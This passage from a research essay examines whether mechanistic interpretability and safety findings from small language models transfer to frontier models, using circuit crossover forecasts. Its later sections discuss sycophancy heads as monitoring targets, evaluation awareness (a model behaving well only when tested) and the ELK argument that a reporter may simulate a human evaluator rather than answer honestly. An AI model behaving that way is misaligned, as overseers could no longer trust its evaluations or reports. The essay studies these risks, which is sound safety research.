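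Two entries in the table are doubtful. For fact recall in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the table lists one removal, but the paper's text gives eight. Venkatesh reports that the smallest Pythia model has no measurable circuit for completing repeated patterns, but Bayat Makou and colleagues found copying circuits in Pythia models as small as 70 million parameters. Venkatesh's test may have been too hard for so small a model.

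Qwen3 also shares keys and values, but no single head dominated among its readers. The strongest accounted for only 15 to 22% of the margin, depending on model size. Gao and Gao removed individual heads only at the end of the prompt and in the upper half of the model, so they could have missed a bottleneck in the first layer. When they examined the shared values directly in the 4-billion-parameter model, three of the 72 groups they tested carried about half the information about which label was which. So how concentrated a circuit looks depends partly on what the experimenter removes.

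Venkatesh reports a possible change of mechanism with size, which seems to happen between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. For the name task, the most important head is in the last layer of the smallest Qwen2.5 model but in the first layer of the two larger ones. For fact recall, removing the first layer's attention cuts accuracy by 36% in the smallest model, 97% in the middle one and 93% in the largest.

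The larger models might need first-layer attention for almost any text, not just for names and facts, in which case removing it would ruin performance on both. Measuring the damage on unrelated text would help show whether it is specific to these tasks. With only one model at each size, the difference between sizes could also be an accident of particular training runs.

### Training that stops early

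The small-model experiments usually repeat the same examples many times. Developers of large language models usually fix the amount of training in advance, use most of the text only once or a few times, and stop while the loss is still falling. This contrast affects each forecasting measurement differently.

Circuit efficiency describes the balance between circuits at convergence. In a shorter run, the norm still depends on where training started and which circuits formed first. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, for example, unused weights take about 23,000 steps to halve. A run of 100,000 steps is long enough to shrink them considerably, but it may not be long enough for the more efficient circuit to replace one that is nearly as efficient.

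Weight decay could still influence which strategy a model keeps. Varma and colleagues cite concurrent work in which in-context copying faded without weight decay but stayed strong with it. They suspect that circuit efficiency explains this too, since copying generalises. If so, a crossover measured at one strength of weight decay may not apply to a large model trained at another, at least after limited training.

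When a model passes through its data only once, the critical dataset size loses its usual meaning. Storing an example helps only if it or something close to it appears again. Dataset size and training length also become the same quantity. A threshold curve measured with thousands of passes might still be useful for text that recurs often, but not for most of the training data.

Song and Ye's memorisation time has no counterpart in a single pass through the data, because a network can't predict a random label it has never seen, however long it trains on new ones. Their generalisation time is easier to adapt, because it can be counted in updates or tokens. Aoyama and colleagues did this when they predicted the onset of induction heads in language models.

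The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues suits language-model training best, because their networks receive new sequences throughout training and the formula includes the number of training steps. But the formula needs an ideal predictor for each strategy, and nobody can write these down for language in general. Swapped labels are a limited substitute, because we know what answer each strategy should give. We would still need to estimate how much each strategy lowers the loss on ordinary training text.

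A forecast for a model straight out of pretraining may not hold after further training. Gao and Gao compared the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version trained to follow instructions. The pull of the examples and the pull of word meaning both grew by a factor of about 2.5, so the balance between them hardly changed. They had expected only the pull of word meaning to grow. They also trained a model for 400 steps on prompts with many examples. This tripled the effect of removing the readers but left the brakes about the same, although they had expected the brakes to get stronger.

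## What a forecast would settle about interpretability and safety findings

Suppose a researcher discovers how a small model does something relevant to safety and wants to know whether the finding holds in a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable of its time. A crossover forecast supports only one step in the argument from the small model to the frontier model.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examines sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false statement. It reports that a small set of attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, carries a signal that a statement is false. Silencing those heads raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy in judging facts (69% before, 70% after). If the same heads had the same function in a much larger model, engineers could monitor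 them.

### The transfer argument

The inference from the small model to the large one has three premises:

1. The finding depends on a particular circuit.
2. That circuit dominates in the small model.
3. No rival circuit overtakes it before the target size.

A crossover forecast supports only the third premise. Researchers test the first by removing the circuit and the second by measuring how much each circuit contributes. If each premise independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 73%. Certainty about the third would raise this only to 81%.

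The forecast only partly supports even the third premise, because it covers only the competing circuits that someone has measured. It can't include a circuit that first appears in larger models, because smaller models provide no data on it to extrapolate from.

The argument also assumes that a circuit in a large model can count as "the same" circuit as one in a smaller model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways two circuits can correspond: their function, their position, when they develop during training, how they connect to other parts, and where they lie in the space of possible weights. He compared heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds at each size. The heads developed at around 1,000 training steps at every size, somewhat earlier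 in the larger models, but their positions varied much more. A matching function may be enough to support a claim about what a model can do, but a monitor attached to particular heads also depends on their positions, which a correct crossover forecast wouldn't provide.

### Three possible forecasts

Suppose a finding about a circuit comes from a model with 2 billion parameters, and the target model has 400 billion. A forecaster gives a 90% interval for the model size at which a known rival circuit overtakes the first.

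If the interval runs from 1 trillion to 20 trillion parameters, it lies wholly above the target model's 400 billion, and the researcher may claim that this rival probably hasn't taken over in that model. If the chance of error is equal at each end, there is a 5% chance that the crossing comes below 1 trillion parameters, and a smaller chance that it comes below 400 billion. The researcher still has to find the circuit in the large model and check that removing it has the expected effect, but this is easier than starting from nothing because the researcher knows what to look for.

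An interval from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters lies wholly below the target, so the researcher may claim that the small model is probably a poor guide to the mechanism in the large one. The finding could still be true, since the new circuit might share the property that matters, just as the Clock and the Pizza both give correct sums. The researcher has to check which circuit the large model uses and then test the finding again on that circuit. An open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) just above 100 billion parameters would be a good place to study the new circuit first, but the researcher would still have to check the target, because the two circuits' curves can cross more than once.

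The third possibility is an interval that contains the target, say from 40 billion to 4 trillion parameters. The researcher can then claim only a probability. If the crossing is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval on a logarithmic scale, there is a 50% chance that it comes before 400 billion. The researcher has to establish which circuit dominates in the large model before relying on the finding. Most forecasts today would probably be of this kind if they stated their uncertainty accurately, because small errors in the fitted curves move an extrapolated crossing so far.

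Measuring an intermediate model narrows the interval, though sometimes not by much. If the original circuit still leads at 70 billion parameters, the chance of a crossing before 400 billion falls only from 50% to 43%. If it still leads at 200 billion, the chance falls to 23%.

### Safety-relevant behaviour across model sizes

Behaviour that matters for safety changes with model size, but often irregularly. One example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 13 models on insecure code and found a larger effect in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 that was driven by models above 200 billion parameters. The smallest models showed almost no effect, and the paper cites an earlier study that found no significant trend between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters.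 An extrapolation from those small models would have missed the change.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured susceptibility with a different set of tests and found almost the same level in the 4-billion-parameter and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. Susceptibility could still rise at much larger sizes. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the smaller version lost nearly six percentage points of general capability during the harmful training, so some of its bad answers may reflect damage to the model.

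A size effect can also reverse from one generation of models to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, where a higher score is worse. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model scored 1.94 and the smaller Flash model 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro scored 1.46 and Flash 1.53. A change in training methods could explain the reversal, but the paper can't confirm that the methods changed. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) likewise suggests that post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, affects refusals more than size does. It found that refusals vary less within a model family than between families, although it compared only a few generations.

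A safety score can improve even when safety awareness hardly changes. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested models on planning physical tasks. Across 18 open models, the ability to produce workable plans rose with size, while "safety intention", the paper's measure of safety awareness, stayed between 38% and 57%. The share of safe plans was roughly the product of the two. To use invented numbers, if a small model scores 40% on workable plans and 45% on safety intention, about 18% of its plans are safe. If a large model scores 90% and 50%, about 45% are. The safety score more than doubles, mostly because the larger model plans better.

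### Behaviour and mechanism

None of those results shows whether the mechanism changed. Pandey studied the attention heads in twelve models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. At every size, many of the heads most involved in sycophancy were also among those most involved in judging false statements. The overlap ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

Smaller models relied on the shared heads to resist false statements, but at 70 billion parameters, replacing the heads' outputs with averages no longer had the expected effect. Removing the signal itself from the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B still raised sycophancy by 27 percentage points. The most likely explanation, which Pandey also gives, is that other parts of the large model carry the signal too.

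This is the best evidence here of a mechanism changing with size, but it isn't a crossover, because the same signal gains more routes and no rival overtakes it. A forecast of the third premise could be right even if the first premise, that the behaviour depends on these particular heads, is false for the large model.

Behaviour can also change while the mechanism persists. When Meta updated the post-training of its 70-billion-parameter Llama model, sycophancy fell tenfold, but Pandey found that the shared heads remained.

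*Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured how much of the response to sycophancy prompts ran through the feed-forward layers, relative to the path that bypasses them, in five Qwen models of 2 billion to 14 billion parameters. It concluded that this balance depends more on the post-training recipe than on size, but the data don't clearly support that. Within Qwen3.5, the ratio was nearly the same at 2 billion and 4 billion parameters (0.34 and 0.32). Within Qwen2.5, it fell from 1.06 at 7 billion to 0.23 at 14 billion. That drop could be an effect of size or a chance difference between the two training runs.

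A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use might behave well only when tested. Researchers often measure this ability, called evaluation awareness, with a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that the probe's signal grows as a power law in model size across four families. Manek's *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested more sizes within each family and found no such law. The probe's score rose and fell with size in Qwen2.5, and in Gemma 2 it fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion, where 0.5 is chance.

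In Qwen2.5, the layer with the strongest signal also moved earlier as model size increased. It was near the end of the network at 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, in the middle at 7 billion, and at the very beginning at 14 billion and 32 billion. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly, but warns that finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it.

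The layer where the probe works best is another reason to doubt that this reveals a new mechanism. The 14-billion-parameter model has 48 layers, and its best reading comes from the first, before any attention. At that point the network has only looked up a vector for each token. Averaging a probe over those vectors amounts to a weighted count of the words in the prompt, so it can't detect an abstract representation of the situation.

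Monitoring can become more accurate as models grow even if none of these questions is settled. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that probe error falls with model size in all five families and on all six datasets tested. On one dataset about truthfulness, the exponents imply that going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters cuts the error by 38% in one family and 85% in another. A forecaster therefore needs a separate curve for each family. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also tests the effect of size only within families, for the same reasons that made Pythia and Qwen2.5 hard to compare.

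No study here shows one circuit overtaking another, as models grow, for a behaviour that matters for safety.

### Honest reporters and simulated humans

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a theoretical argument that such a crossover could happen. In its hypothetical example, a model predicts what a camera in a vault will show, and a second component, the reporter, answers questions such as whether a diamond is still in the vault. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to check.

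Two kinds of reporter would fit that training perfectly. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal information into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. They disagree when a thief replaces the diamond but leaves the video unchanged, because only the simulator then reports that the diamond is safe.

Training might favour the honest reporter if it penalises complexity, and Christiano and colleagues name weight decay as one possible penalty. The simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, whose complexity doesn't depend on the predictor's size. The honest reporter, or direct translator, only has to locate each human concept in the predictor's model of the world, which is simple when that model is small but may become more complicated as it grows. Christiano and colleagues write, "Eventually direct translation will be more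 complex than human imitation".

As in the efficiency account of grokking, two circuits fit the training data, and training selects the one with the lower penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator takes 10 million bits to describe and the translator's description is 0.1% as long as the predictor's. Their penalties are equal when the predictor takes 10 billion bits to describe. If the translator's description levels off below 10 million bits, its penalty stays lower at every predictor size.

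The original argument is narrower than the claim that large models become dishonest. It concerns the size of the predictor's model of the world, which needn't track its parameter count. Christiano and colleagues were looking for any conceivable case in which a training strategy fails, and they describe their own example, a predictor that thinks in terms of low-level physics, as not particularly realistic. The simulator also doesn't need a motive to please people. As *clarifying what elk is trying to achieve* explains, the worry is that reasoning out an answer independently may be simpler than extracting the right one from the predictor.

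One reply is that the simulated human could have help from AI systems, which would make the simulator more complex as computing power grows. This may postpone the crossing, but the complexity of the best human explanation could have a limit. Another reply is that the translator can reuse the predictor's work. This saves at most the fixed complexity of the human model if training penalises complexity, but the saving can keep growing if training penalises computing time, so larger models might be more likely to answer honestly. That advantage could disappear if the training questions are easy enough for the simulator to answer quickly. Large models may also keep concepts close to human ones, which would keep translation simple.

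The assumption that simulating a human is much simpler than translating has proved hard to avoid. The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, later reviewed 197 proposed solutions, and several of the counterexamples in its *ELK prize results* make the same assumption again.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result that doesn't involve model size. If the evaluator makes mistakes outside the training data, and training doesn't favor any of the systems that perform optimally on that data, then training may produce a simulator of the evaluator even when all the training feedback is correct. If the feedback contains errors that a system can learn, every sufficiently capable system will be such a simulator. They assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the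 theorem doesn't cover the mismatch in variables behind the 2021 argument.

Both arguments imply that a forecaster couldn't tell from training accuracy which reporter had been learned. In modular addition, experimenters can detect a memorising circuit by testing it on unseen sums because they know the answers, but here people lack the answers to exactly the questions on which the two reporters differ. Someone could train each reporter separately in an artificial world where the experimenter knows every hidden fact, then compare their parameter norms as the predictor grows. Nobody appears to have done this.

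### Forecasting compared with looking

Repeating the analysis on a larger open-weight model often takes less computation than forecasting. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about 6. A modest forecasting study might train ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 10 million to 160 million parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter. This training would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

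| Work on a model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads, using 200 prompts of 100 tokens | Operations | Relative to the forecasting study |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one known set of heads | 3 × 10¹⁵ | Less than one ten-thousandth |
| Remove every head in turn | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | About one third |
| Test every connection between heads in different layers | 3.6 × 10²² | About 900 times |

These estimates omit researchers' time and the expensive hardware needed to hold a large model. They still explain why Pandey could trace connections between heads in Gemma-2-2B but calls the same work "compute-intractable" at 70 billion parameters.

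If removing a known circuit is enough to test the finding, the researcher should run that test on the largest open model available. Forecasting makes more sense when the test needs a full map of connections, or when the target is larger than any open model or doesn't exist yet. Open models are also limited evidence about the target, because developers usually release one training run per size and their training recipes may differ from the target's.

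### Unknown and ambiguous sizes

Developers of closed frontier models rarely publish parameter counts, so an outsider may not know which of the three cases applies. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* excludes closed models from its size trends for this reason. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* places GPT-4o among the models above 200 billion parameters, although OpenAI hasn't published its size.

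Having to guess the size of an undisclosed model adds to the forecast's uncertainty. If the crossover size and the model's size are each uncertain by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, their ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 4.7. The developer could remove the error from guessing the model's size, without revealing the exact size, by saying whether it is above or below a stated range.

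Many large models also have two sizes, a total parameter count and a smaller active count, because they use a mixture-of-experts design that sends each token through only some of the parameters. Mixtral-8x7B, one of the models Pandey studied, has about 47 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active. If a forecast puts the crossover between 20 billion and 40 billion parameters, Mixtral is above that range by its total count but below it by its active count.

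Counting total rather than active parameters can also change a measured trend. DeepSeek-V3.1, which showed the largest effect in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, has 671 billion parameters in total but only about 37 billion active. By active parameters, it is close in size to ordinary 32-billion-parameter models.

In a mixture-of-experts model, total parameters may matter more for how much the model can memorise, and active parameters for how much computation it can apply to a token. A crossover between memorising and generalising could therefore depend on both. The safest approach is to forecast from small mixture-of-experts models with the same proportion of active parameters as the target model. Outsiders can do this only if the developer publishes that proportion.

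### False assurance

One objection is that such uncertain forecasts could do harm. A reader may take "the crossover is probably above the target" to mean "the safety finding holds", even though two premises remain untested. An interval can also look precise while leaving out errors in the shape of the curve.

Researchers who apply a finding to models of another size without a forecast are already assuming that no crossover occurs between the two sizes. Forecasting an explicit range of sizes for the crossover lets others criticize that assumption, and forecasters can learn from the range because it can turn out to be wrong.

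Whether a forecast leads a team to catch more failures or fewer depends on what the team would have done without it. Suppose 20 of 100 small-model findings fail at the target size, and a forecasting method flags 16 of those 20. A team that would otherwise have rechecked nothing can recheck the flagged findings and catch 16 failures. But if the team would have rechecked all 100, checking only the flagged ones means missing four failures it would have caught. A team that is able to repeat the analysis on the large model should therefore do so even when the forecast is favourable.
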